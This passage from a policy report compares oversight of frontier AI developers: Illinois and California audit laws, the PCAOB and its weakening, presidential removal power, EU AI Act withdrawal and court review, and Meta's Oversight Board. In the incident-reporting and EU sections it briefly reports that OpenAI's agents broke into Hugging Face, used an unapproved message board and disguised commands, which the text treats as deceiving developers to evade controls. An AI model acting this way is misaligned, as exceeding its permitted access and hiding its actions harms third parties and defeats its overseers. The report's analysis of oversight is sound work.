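| California AB 1405 | Normally the company under audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | The company under audit | The same agency, or the state accountancy board for accountants | No |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No audit required | – | – | – | – |

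An auditor that California had removed from its register could still work under the Illinois Act, which does not mention the register. A developer that hired such an auditor would, however, have trouble showing that the auditor had the "demonstrated competence" Illinois requires. Illinois could prevent such hires by accepting only auditors in good standing in California. More legislation seems likely. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit."

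### Following the rules and being safe

The Illinois audit mainly tests procedure. An auditor can confirm from the minutes that senior managers reviewed a model's safeguards, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. A framework has to describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds and reduces risk, but the Act sets no minimum for either. This gives developers a reason to promise less. OpenAI, for example, says only that it "may" seek outside input, a commitment it could hardly break.

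California came closer to setting a standard for safety itself. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards, one for meeting the law and a stricter one for systems that went well beyond it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, which has no commission, the agency identifies suitable standards with help from working groups.

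Passing an audit can also give false reassurance. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be 100 percent accurate across all demographic groups when tested with a civil liberties group's method. Even if true, the claim did not address the lawsuits over how Clearview had collected people's photographs. A developer could similarly respond to a question about a dangerous model by citing an excellent compliance report.

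The Illinois audit does reach the top of the company in one respect, because the auditor must assess how the developer has designated and empowered the senior people responsible for its controls. An auditor could therefore report that the head of safety has a senior title but can't delay a launch, which might be the report's most useful finding about top-level safety decisions.

With one audit a year, a decision made in February might not appear in a public report until the following year, by which time the company could have released several more models.

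Illinois requires incident reports sooner, within 72 hours of a developer having reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it did. Three of the Act's four kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused none of these. The fourth involves a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents used an unapproved message board and some disguised their commands, so there is a reasonable case that the fourth kind applied.

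### What an auditor can honestly conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors test a developer's practices against the law and the best practice in the industry, as well as the developer's own policies. An auditor could then fault a developer for following a poor rule. Auditors would also use governance records and interviews with staff to examine how the developer makes its safety decisions.

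They propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- **Level 2** requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor looks at risks across the whole company.
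- **Level 3** takes still less for granted, but is not yet feasible.
- **Level 4**, also not yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter.

For a decision such as Astra's release, a level 1 auditor might conclude that the test results it received support OpenAI's claims about the model. A level 2 auditor might also find out whether the committee that approved the release had seen the worrying results as well as the good ones, but it could not rule out that a few people had hidden a result from both the committee and the auditor. Ruling that out would require a level 4 audit. No auditor can currently know enough to certify that management hid nothing.

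The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The Illinois Act gives auditors enough access for much of the work at level 2, but a developer could probably satisfy the Act with less. The paper also says an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true, for example after a major change to a model, but the Act requires a new audit only once a year.

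Brundage and colleagues propose overseeing the auditors through an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI developers and could gain work from an auditing requirement. But the nonprofit could also put these employers out of business, which makes the proposal more credible.

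### Employees who know more than the records show

An auditor below level 4 needs employees to mention what the documents leave out. The Illinois Act protects "covered employees" who report a problem to the state, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the authority to investigate it. This list doesn't include the auditor, so an employee who told the auditor about a hidden test result would have to rely on other laws for protection, even though the state requires the audit. Adding auditors to the list would be an easy improvement.

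The protection also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who found a problem while repairing a server might not be covered, although Illinois' general whistleblower law would still apply.

Covered employees can report either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. A violation is much easier to show, because breaking the company's own framework counts as one. An employee can therefore report a skipped test without arguing that it could lead to more than 50 deaths.

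Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who reported every month and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, except those who are accused. If employees trust the channel enough to use it, directors get information that does not depend on the chief executive's summary.

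California lets employees sue for retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini, whereas the Illinois Act creates no private right to sue. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

### The auditors' auditor in finance

Brundage and colleagues want to imitate the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and at WorldCom. Until then, American accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another, and each firm could expect a rival to review it in turn. Within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte reviewed the quality controls of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, and passed them.

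A company's audit committee hires a firm to check the company's accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firm and can punish it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the PCAOB and hears appeals against its penalties. A firm that loses its appeal can go to a federal court, and Congress can change or abolish the arrangement.

PCAOB inspectors examine how an audit firm is run, including its ethics and how it pays partners, and review a sample of its audits. They choose the audits by risk, according to the National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*, and review 50 to 60 a year at each of the four largest firms.

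In 2023, 46 percent of the audits that PCAOB inspectors reviewed had at least one serious deficiency, meaning the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The figure fell to 39 percent in 2024, and from 26 to 20 percent at the four largest American firms. Audit quality improved again in 2025, according to a PCAOB report covered in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) and *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026). In August 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) described better results at the six largest firms.

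A deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were false, and the average audit is probably better than the ones inspected, because inspectors look for risky audits. Even so, one in five is a high deficiency rate for the largest firms in a profession with licensing exams and detailed standards. AI safety auditors have neither, so they may well do worse. Nobody will know how well they do until someone checks their audits, which is a good reason to set up an overseer early.

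The overseer can fail too. It learns little from inspecting a sample of a firm's audits if the firm knows which ones are in it. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million over a scheme in which it obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. PCAOB employees, some of whom moved to KPMG, passed on the information, and the firm used it to improve its files before inspectors saw them.

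### A year of changes at the PCAOB

Republicans in Congress tried to fold the PCAOB into the SEC through the summer 2025 budget bill, to save about $771 million over ten years. The PCAOB survived because the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, ruled on procedural grounds that the plan did not belong in the bill, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate’s Nonpartisan Referee*.

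The SEC appoints and removes the PCAOB's five members and approves its budget and standards. *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates, Signals Board Member Salary* (Ho) reported that SEC chairman Paul Atkins forced out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams. In January 2026 the SEC named four new members, including a retired partner of the audit firm EY as chair, and kept one member for continuity (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back*, 2026).

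The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52 percent, to about $323,000, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending, Board* (2026). CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reports that Atkins called the cut "fiscal discipline." The old salaries were very high for public service, but were partly meant to attract people who could earn as much at the firms they would inspect.

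In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* (Corso, 2026). The rule dates only from 2024 and may have cost more than it was worth, but dropping it would remove one layer of outside review of audit firms.

Within about a year, the SEC changed the PCAOB's leaders and pay without any change in the law, and the new leaders began to change its rules. An AI audit overseer built on the same model would be just as exposed to such changes. The evidence does not prove that the PCAOB has become lenient, and new management alone does not explain the better results, because deficiency rates were already falling under Williams.

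### Who can dismiss the overseer

Congress originally gave PCAOB members more protection by letting the SEC remove them only for good cause, under a demanding procedure. A small Nevada accounting firm, which the PCAOB had criticised, and a group called the Free Enterprise Fund challenged this in court. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the arrangement was unconstitutional.

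The Court objected to the two layers of protection from removal. The SEC commissioners could remove PCAOB members only for cause, and the Court assumed that the President could remove the commissioners only for cause. If the President thought a PCAOB member was doing a bad job, he could not dismiss the member himself. He had to leave the decision to the commissioners, and he could not dismiss them just because they disagreed with him about whether there was good cause. The Court struck down the members' protection and left the rest of the PCAOB in place. The SEC could then remove members at will, but the commissioners still seemed to have their own protection.

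That layer has probably gone too. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the President can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had been the legal basis for independent federal agencies. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, so he must be able to remove the people who use it. In the majority's view, an agency uses that power when it carries out Congress's commands against private parties, for example by making binding rules, deciding cases or suing.

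The SEC does all three, so the President can probably dismiss its commissioners at will, and the commissioners can dismiss the PCAOB's members. The ruling left open whether a President can directly remove lower officials whom an agency's leaders appoint, but he may not need to if he can replace the leaders.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the main exception. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition." *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. Either way, a new AI agency could hardly claim a similar history. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered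 independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts cited the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as his examples of offices without executive power.

A federal commission that could block a model's release would be using power against a private company, so Congress probably could not protect its members from dismissal by the President, who would then be the final reviewer within the executive branch. A court could still overturn an unlawful decision, but it would not usually consider whether a lawful one was wise. A purely advisory commission could not block a release. It might have a better claim to protection, though the Court did not say exactly where executive power ends.

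Congress can still make a commission harder to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring Senate approval of its members, a minimum number present before it can act, or more than a simple majority for its decisions. The effect of these rules would depend on what happens when the commission cannot act. Suppose it has five members and needs four votes, and the President dismisses two who oppose a release. If the law forbids release without the commission's approval, the developer has to wait until the Senate confirms replacements, but if the law allows release unless the commission objects, the developer can release the model.

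The President cannot remove state officials, which is an advantage of the Illinois and California laws. But Congress could override those laws. The Illinois Act also lets a developer follow a federal law instead, if the state decides that the federal law requires audits at least as strict. Illinois would then have to monitor whether the federal audits stayed strict under a new President.

### Letting someone else choose the auditor

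Even a well-protected overseer has a harder job if each developer can pick its own auditor. Raji and colleagues argue that auditors' selection and pay should be independent of the companies they audit, and they propose that a regulator or accreditation body assign the auditors. They cite the reporting of an audit of HireVue, which sells AI hiring tools, as an example of how a company can manipulate even a hired consultant's work when it controls publication.

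The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the state's regulator that randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid those auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. Rechecking a judgement about AI safety is also much harder than repeating a smoke measurement.

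One objection is that there are too few experts. Suppose a regulator has eight qualified audit firms for a particular developer. If three do other business with the developer, two employ its recent staff and one is busy, only two remain. The developer could guess which it would get, and the best firm for the job might not be either of them. Strict accreditation could make the shortage worse by favouring large accounting firms, which are good at paperwork, over small research groups that understand the models. AB 1405 already exempts licensed accountants from its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards.

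Another objection is that the industry could capture a body that assigns all the auditors. It would have to win over only that body, whereas companies that choose their own auditors must each find a lenient one. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers have knowledge the state needs, but they will also help write the criteria for the people who audit their employers.

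An assigned auditor can also fail to test for an important problem. Raji and colleagues point out that the US government's regular tests of facial recognition overlooked racial differences for years. Some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The government began measuring these differences only after outside researchers published their own audit, so a system of assigned auditors should also let outside researchers conduct audits without an assignment.

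Assignment also does not stop auditors from selling other services to the developers they audit. An assigned auditor might go easy on a developer that could later hire it as a consultant. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there. Congress responded to the Enron scandal by banning audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The Illinois Act forbids a "financial interest", which would clearly cover shares but might not cover a consulting contract. A full ban on such contracts would be safer, but it would leave fewer auditors available.

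Paying for assigned auditors should be easier than finding them. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, so no company can withhold its share after a harsh inspection. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of running its AI law. It could collect audit fees the same way and hire the auditors itself.

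## The European Union: a regulator whose decisions go to court

A bad finding cannot stop a release under any of the American audit laws. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), has been able to ask a developer to take a model off the European market and fine it for refusing. This power comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Commission can act without going to court first, whereas an American attorney general usually has to persuade a judge before a company must change anything. A developer that wants to stop the Commission can sue it in the EU's courts in Luxembourg, where the chain of review ends.

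The Act covers any general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) placed on the EU market, wherever its developer is based. Developers have stricter duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. They must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

### From an information request to a recall

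Only the Commission can enforce these duties. It does so through its AI Office, which is a department of the Commission and not an independent agency.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

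*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which give the evaluators very good access. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, including the model's weights, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are testing. When it chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the past 12 months. That will complicate its search, because many of the best evaluators have recently signed agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic.

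A scientific panel of 60 experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, according to the Future of Life Institute. But Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" act on an alert, so the panel cannot compel it to act.

Article 93 gives the Commission the power to block. It can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the condition is stricter for the milder step. A request to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern", while a request to withdraw a model need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

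Article 94 gives the developer procedural rights by applying the EU's general rules on product checks. Under those rules, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases, the company can respond afterwards. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages.

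The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is higher. This is far more than the $3 million maximum in Illinois, but 3 percent of turnover is only about 11 days' revenue. For a fast-growing company it is fewer days, because the fine is based on the previous year's turnover. A developer whose revenue rose from €20 billion to €60 billion would pay at most €600 million, less than four days of its current revenue. If a disputed model brought in a large part of that revenue, the company might find it cheaper to ignore the request for a few weeks and pay the fine, although the Commission could fine it again if it continued.

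The implementing regulation gives the Commission a stronger power to "order" interim measures that keep a model off the market in urgent cases where there appears to be an infringement. A developer would probably challenge such an order in court. It could argue that the Commission had given itself a power the legislature never granted, because the Act refers to requesting a restriction and authorised the Commission to write detailed rules about evaluations and fines.

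### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance another way.

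The safety chapter requires a signatory to divide responsibility for systemic risk within the company. Somebody must manage each risk, somebody must monitor how well that works, and a board committee or other suitable independent body must oversee them. That body should also receive assurance from internal auditors or, where appropriate, external ones. This arrangement resembles the White House Accord, though the Code came first and a regulator monitors whether signatories follow it.

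Before releasing a model that poses systemic risk, signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test it. A developer can skip these tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough and found none. The second exception was probably unavoidable because there are so few evaluators, but it could exempt a very dangerous model from outside testing.

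Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises to go ahead only if the model meets them. It gives the AI Office a report explaining its decision, normally by the time the model goes on sale. The office does not have to approve the report, so it might not read it until the day of the release. The office also promised to focus on whether signatories follow the Code and to trust them more than other developers. The Future of Life Institute infers that other people who can report breaches may therefore matter more.

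### The first four months of enforcement

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls informal technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29 and describes two sets of requests. One asked about security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission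 was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, so it is unclear how many companies received the safety questions.

The break-in at Hugging Face was an early test for the Commission. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, relaying a Euronews report, says the Commission found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary accounts of their incidents inadequate and demanded detailed information from both. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

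The EU may not have had power over the break-in. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and specialists cited by Hardwareluxx thought it did not apply to the break-in. A Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48. If the specialists are right, the EU's strongest powers do not cover several of the gravest decisions, such as restarting a dangerous test or giving employees a new model.

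By early December, the Commission had apparently not announced a fine, a restriction or a finding that any developer of a general-purpose model had broken the Act. This is not surprising after four months, since its competition investigations often take years. Virkkunen has said that a company should not put a system it calls very dangerous on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*), but the Commission has not yet enforced that view against anyone.

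The Commission does not depend on developers for its budget or appointments, but it has reasons to hesitate. It wants European companies to have access to the best models, and the American government has repeatedly objected to EU rules that affect American technology companies.

### What the judges examine

The EU's courts can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, as Recital 169 confirms. A developer first has two months, plus ten days, to ask the General Court to annul a decision because the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law, so the higher court does not normally reconsider the facts.

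In a safety dispute, much depends on how closely judges examine the technical evidence. The leading case on a product with uncertain dangers is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). In December 1998 the EU's member states, acting through the Council, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because they feared it would breed bacteria resistant to the drugs doctors use. The EU's scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern.

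Pfizer, the only manufacturer, sued and lost. The court said that when an institution assesses complicated scientific facts, judges should look for a manifest error or an abuse of power and not substitute their own assessment. The institution can act before the science is certain, but not because of a purely hypothetical risk. If it departs from its experts' advice, it needs reasons of at least equal scientific weight. In *Tetra Laval*, a merger case decided in 2005, the Court of Justice added that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion.

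Suppose the Commission asks a developer to withdraw a model because the model carried out a serious cyberattack in 30 percent of test runs. The judges could ask whether the tests were sound and whether the Commission ignored the developer's better results. They would be unlikely to decide for themselves whether a 30 percent rate is too dangerous. In *Pfizer*, the court upheld the ban without deciding that virginiamycin was harmful.

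A court can also annul a sensible decision because of how it was made. If the Commission withdrew a dangerous model but skipped the developer's ten-day hearing without an urgent reason, it might lose. The judges cannot then write better safeguards or attach conditions to the model's return. They send the matter back to the Commission, which can withdraw the model again after a proper hearing, but the model might be on sale in the meantime.

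The Court has much more freedom over fines. Under Article 101, it can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, replacing the Commission's judgement with its own. EU review is therefore most thorough on how much a developer should pay, which matters less to the public than whether the model stays on the market.

The member states' governments jointly choose the judges for renewable six-year terms. A judge who wants another term has some reason not to upset their own government, but the courts publish no dissents, so a government cannot easily find out how its judge voted. No government can dismiss a judge, whereas the President can probably now remove the American commissioners. If the EU's legislature dislikes a ruling on the AI Act, it can change the law for future cases.

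### Who can sue when the Commission does nothing

A developer can always challenge a Commission decision addressed to it, but someone who thinks the Commission should have withdrawn a model will find it much harder to get a court to hear the case.

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union normally lets a private person ask the EU courts to annul a decision addressed to somebody else only if it concerns them directly and individually. Since the *Plaumann* case in 1963, "individually" has meant that the decision affects them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. The test works badly for dangers that threaten everybody. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several countries argued that the EU's targets for cutting greenhouse gases were too weak to protect them. The Court of Justice held that they had no right to sue, because the targets did not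 concern them individually even though climate change affected each of them differently. A person worried about a pandemic or a cyberattack on hospitals would have the same problem.

Article 265 of the Treaty allows lawsuits over a failure to act, but it helps little here. The applicant first has to call on the institution to act and wait two months. If the Commission refuses, it has taken a position, so there is no longer a failure to act, and the applicant can challenge the refusal only with standing under Article 263. The Commission must also have a duty to act, and the AI Act mostly says that it "may" act, even after its own scientific panel has sent an alert.

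Member states and the European Parliament don't have to show that a decision concerns them individually, so either could sue the Commission for failing to act. They would still have to show that, even with its discretion, the Commission had no lawful choice but to act. A government might sue after a disaster, but it seems unlikely to sue over a risk its own experts disagree about.

In 2025 the General Court received 364 new actions for annulment and 21 for failure to act, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (2026). The figures cover everything from sanctions to farm subsidies. People rarely sue over inaction, though the figures don't measure how many would like to.

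The best-placed private challengers are downstream providers, companies that build AI products on another developer's model. They can complain to the Commission that the developer has broken its duties, including the duty to reduce systemic risk (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing them. In competition law, similar rights have helped complainants challenge the closing of a case, so a downstream provider might succeed too. But if the Commission never opens proceedings, the complainant has no closing decision to challenge. Downstream providers also have little reason to demand that a model be withdrawn, since that would break their own products, and are more likely to complain about missing documentation.

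Members of the public cannot use that channel. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which is open to everyone, expressly excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a person could instead complain to a national authority, which would then ask the Commission to act, but it concedes that this reading of the Act is unconfirmed. People who work with a developer can use an anonymous whistleblower tool.

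The EU could have given outsiders more access to the courts. Since December 2, individuals have been able to go directly to court to enforce the Act's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). In environmental law, some nonprofits can ask an EU institution to reconsider a decision or a failure to act, then challenge the answer in court. A similar right for a few qualified AI safety organisations would let them challenge in court the Commission's reasons for leaving a model on sale. It would also give the Commission more work, and organisations might use it to delay models they dislike for reasons other than safety.

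### A withdrawal request in 2027

Suppose a developer releases a model in the EU on February 1, 2027, and the scientific panel sends an alert four weeks later. The Commission takes nine weeks to evaluate the model and hear the developer. The court dates use the average durations for 2025, which were 16 months in the General Court and 15.1 months for an appeal (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judicial statistics 2025*, 2026).

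| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2027 | The developer releases the model |
| March 1, 2027 | The scientific panel sends an alert |
| March 15, 2027 | The AI Office decides to evaluate the model |
| May 17, 2027 | The Commission requests a withdrawal |
| June 1, 2027 | The developer sues and asks the court to suspend the request |
| Late August 2027 | The court's president rules on the suspension |
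| October 1, 2028 | The General Court gives judgment |
| December 1, 2028 | The loser appeals |
| Early March 2030 | The Court of Justice gives judgment |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a leading model keeps first place for a median of about seven weeks. If every leader lasted that long, the model in this example would have lost its lead before the Commission requested its withdrawal. The lead would change about ten times between the start of the lawsuit and the General Court's judgment, and about 20 times before the final ruling.

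The courts could be slower or faster than this. About a quarter of the General Court's new cases concern intellectual property, mostly trade marks, and a dispute over a model's dangers would be much more complicated than those. *Pfizer* took almost 44 months in the first court alone. But the General Court also has an expedited procedure, and used it to decide a case in eight months when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged its designation as a "gatekeeper" under EU rules for large digital platforms. In the example, an eight-month case would end around February 1, 2028, after about five new leaders had appeared.

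The August 2027 ruling on suspension therefore matters most. A lawsuit does not suspend the Commission's decision, so the developer has to ask for a suspension. It must show a plausible case and a risk of serious, irreparable harm before the judgment, and the court weighs that harm against the public interest. The president of the General Court normally decides alone. If the president refuses, the developer will probably lose the rest of the model's useful commercial life, even if it wins the case in 2028. Granting the suspension would leave the public exposed to the risk throughout that time, whether or not the Commission later wins.

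The conditions for suspending a decision favour the Commission. Judges do not usually treat financial loss as irreparable harm unless it threatens the company's survival. In *Pfizer*, the court's president refused to suspend the ban because public health outweighed the company's losses, and ByteDance also failed to get a suspension. A developer that wins years later can claim compensation, but it has to prove that the Commission's breach was sufficiently serious, which is difficult.

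### The case for ending in a court

There is a strong case that courts are the most legitimate end to a chain of review. In a withdrawal, the Commission investigates the developer, judges the evidence and imposes the measure, so the developer needs someone outside the Commission to check all three. The judges own no shares in the company and will not be seeking a job there. They hear both sides, publish their reasons and apply a law that elected governments and an elected parliament adopted. OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust do not meet all of these conditions. Even the limits on courts' review of technical judgments have a democratic justification, because voters have some influence over the politicians who choose the Commission and almost none over judges.

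The opposing argument is that a court usually acts after the harm and cannot undo it. Withdrawing a model also applies only in the EU, so someone elsewhere could still use it to attack European computers. And the judges cannot start a case themselves, so they will probably never hear about a danger that the Commission misses.

This second argument is convincing for releases, but slow courts are only part of the problem. The other part is that the AI Act lets a model go on sale without approval and stay there until the Commission acts. A new medicine needs approval before it can be sold in the EU. If the Commission refuses, the company can sue, but the medicine normally stays off the market while the courts decide. A three-year case costs the company money and may deprive patients of a good drug, but it does not expose them to a dangerous one. Requiring approval for the few most dangerous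 models would shift the burden of delay to their developers, but it would also delay models that turn out to be safe.

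## Meta's Oversight Board: an outside body whose rulings bind the company

The EU's courts can overrule the Commission because a treaty gives them that power. A company can also voluntarily let an outside body make final decisions, as Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has done for some decisions about what people may post. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg promised that the rulings of a new Oversight Board would be binding "even if I or anyone at Facebook disagrees," according to Scroll.in. The Board is a rare working example of outsiders who can overrule a technology company's chief executive, though removing a post matters far less than releasing a dangerous model. Its powers cover only content, so it cannot rule on the release of Meta's own AI models.

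### From an appeal to a ruling

Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), people who posted or reported content can appeal to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals. The Board's bylaws (2025) give them 15 days to do so. Meta can also refer cases it considers significant and difficult. The Board chooses which cases to hear and prefers those that could guide later decisions.

A committee of Board members has up to 90 days to select a case. Staff then assign it, normally at random, to a panel of five members, at least one of them from the region the post mainly affects. The panel can consult outside experts and ask Meta for more information. The panel's draft ruling goes to the full Board, where a majority can send the case to a new panel. The Board aims to publish a standard ruling within 90 days of announcing the case. In urgent cases the limit is 30 days, and the panel decides without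 a vote of the full Board. Meta then has seven days to comply.

The ruling binds Meta on that post, unless obeying it could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, but it decides whether it can apply the ruling to them. The panel may add recommendations about Meta's rules, and Meta can separately ask the Board for an opinion on a policy. Meta must respond publicly to both within 60 days but doesn't have to follow either. A user can therefore get a post restored while Meta keeps applying the rule behind its removal to everyone else.

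Meta also controls most of the evidence. It must give the panel the post, its history and the reasons for the original decision, but it can refuse further questions if it decides the panel does not reasonably need the answers. When the Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven.

### Who appoints and pays the members

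Meta pays for the Board through a Delaware purpose trust, the same legal form as Anthropic's trust. Meta announced $130 million for the trust in 2019 and later added $150 million, according to the Oversight Board. It cannot take this money back.

Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in total. The Board chooses candidates and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content. According to Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019), the company gave the trustees the power of removal because people it had consulted were worried that the company would keep that power for itself.

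But Meta appoints the trustees. The trust agreement, reproduced in the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), also lets the company tell a trustee to resign around the end of each term without giving a reason. The post pays at least $200,000 a year, so a trustee who wants to stay has some reason not to annoy Meta. Board members are better protected, though not completely. The bylaws promise another term to any eligible member who has fulfilled their contract, but the trust agreement, which prevails if the two conflict, anticipates that the trustees may decide not to keep a member.

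### What Meta can do without the Board's consent

Nobody at Meta can overrule the board's rulings, and the company cannot appeal them. But a user would probably struggle to enforce one in court. Although the charter calls the rulings binding, Meta states in the trust agreement only that its platforms "intend to follow" them. Meta is not known to have defied a ruling.

It has much more freedom over everything around the rulings:

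| What Meta might want to do | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|
| Reject a recommendation | Nobody's, but it must respond in public |
| Rewrite a content policy | Nobody's |
| Keep a new service outside the Board's remit | Nobody's |
| Change which appeals users can submit, within the charter | The trustees' |
| Take away a power the bylaws have given the Board | The trustees' and two-thirds of the Board's members' |
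| Change the charter | A majority of the trustees and of the Board |
| Stop adding money to the trust | Nobody's |

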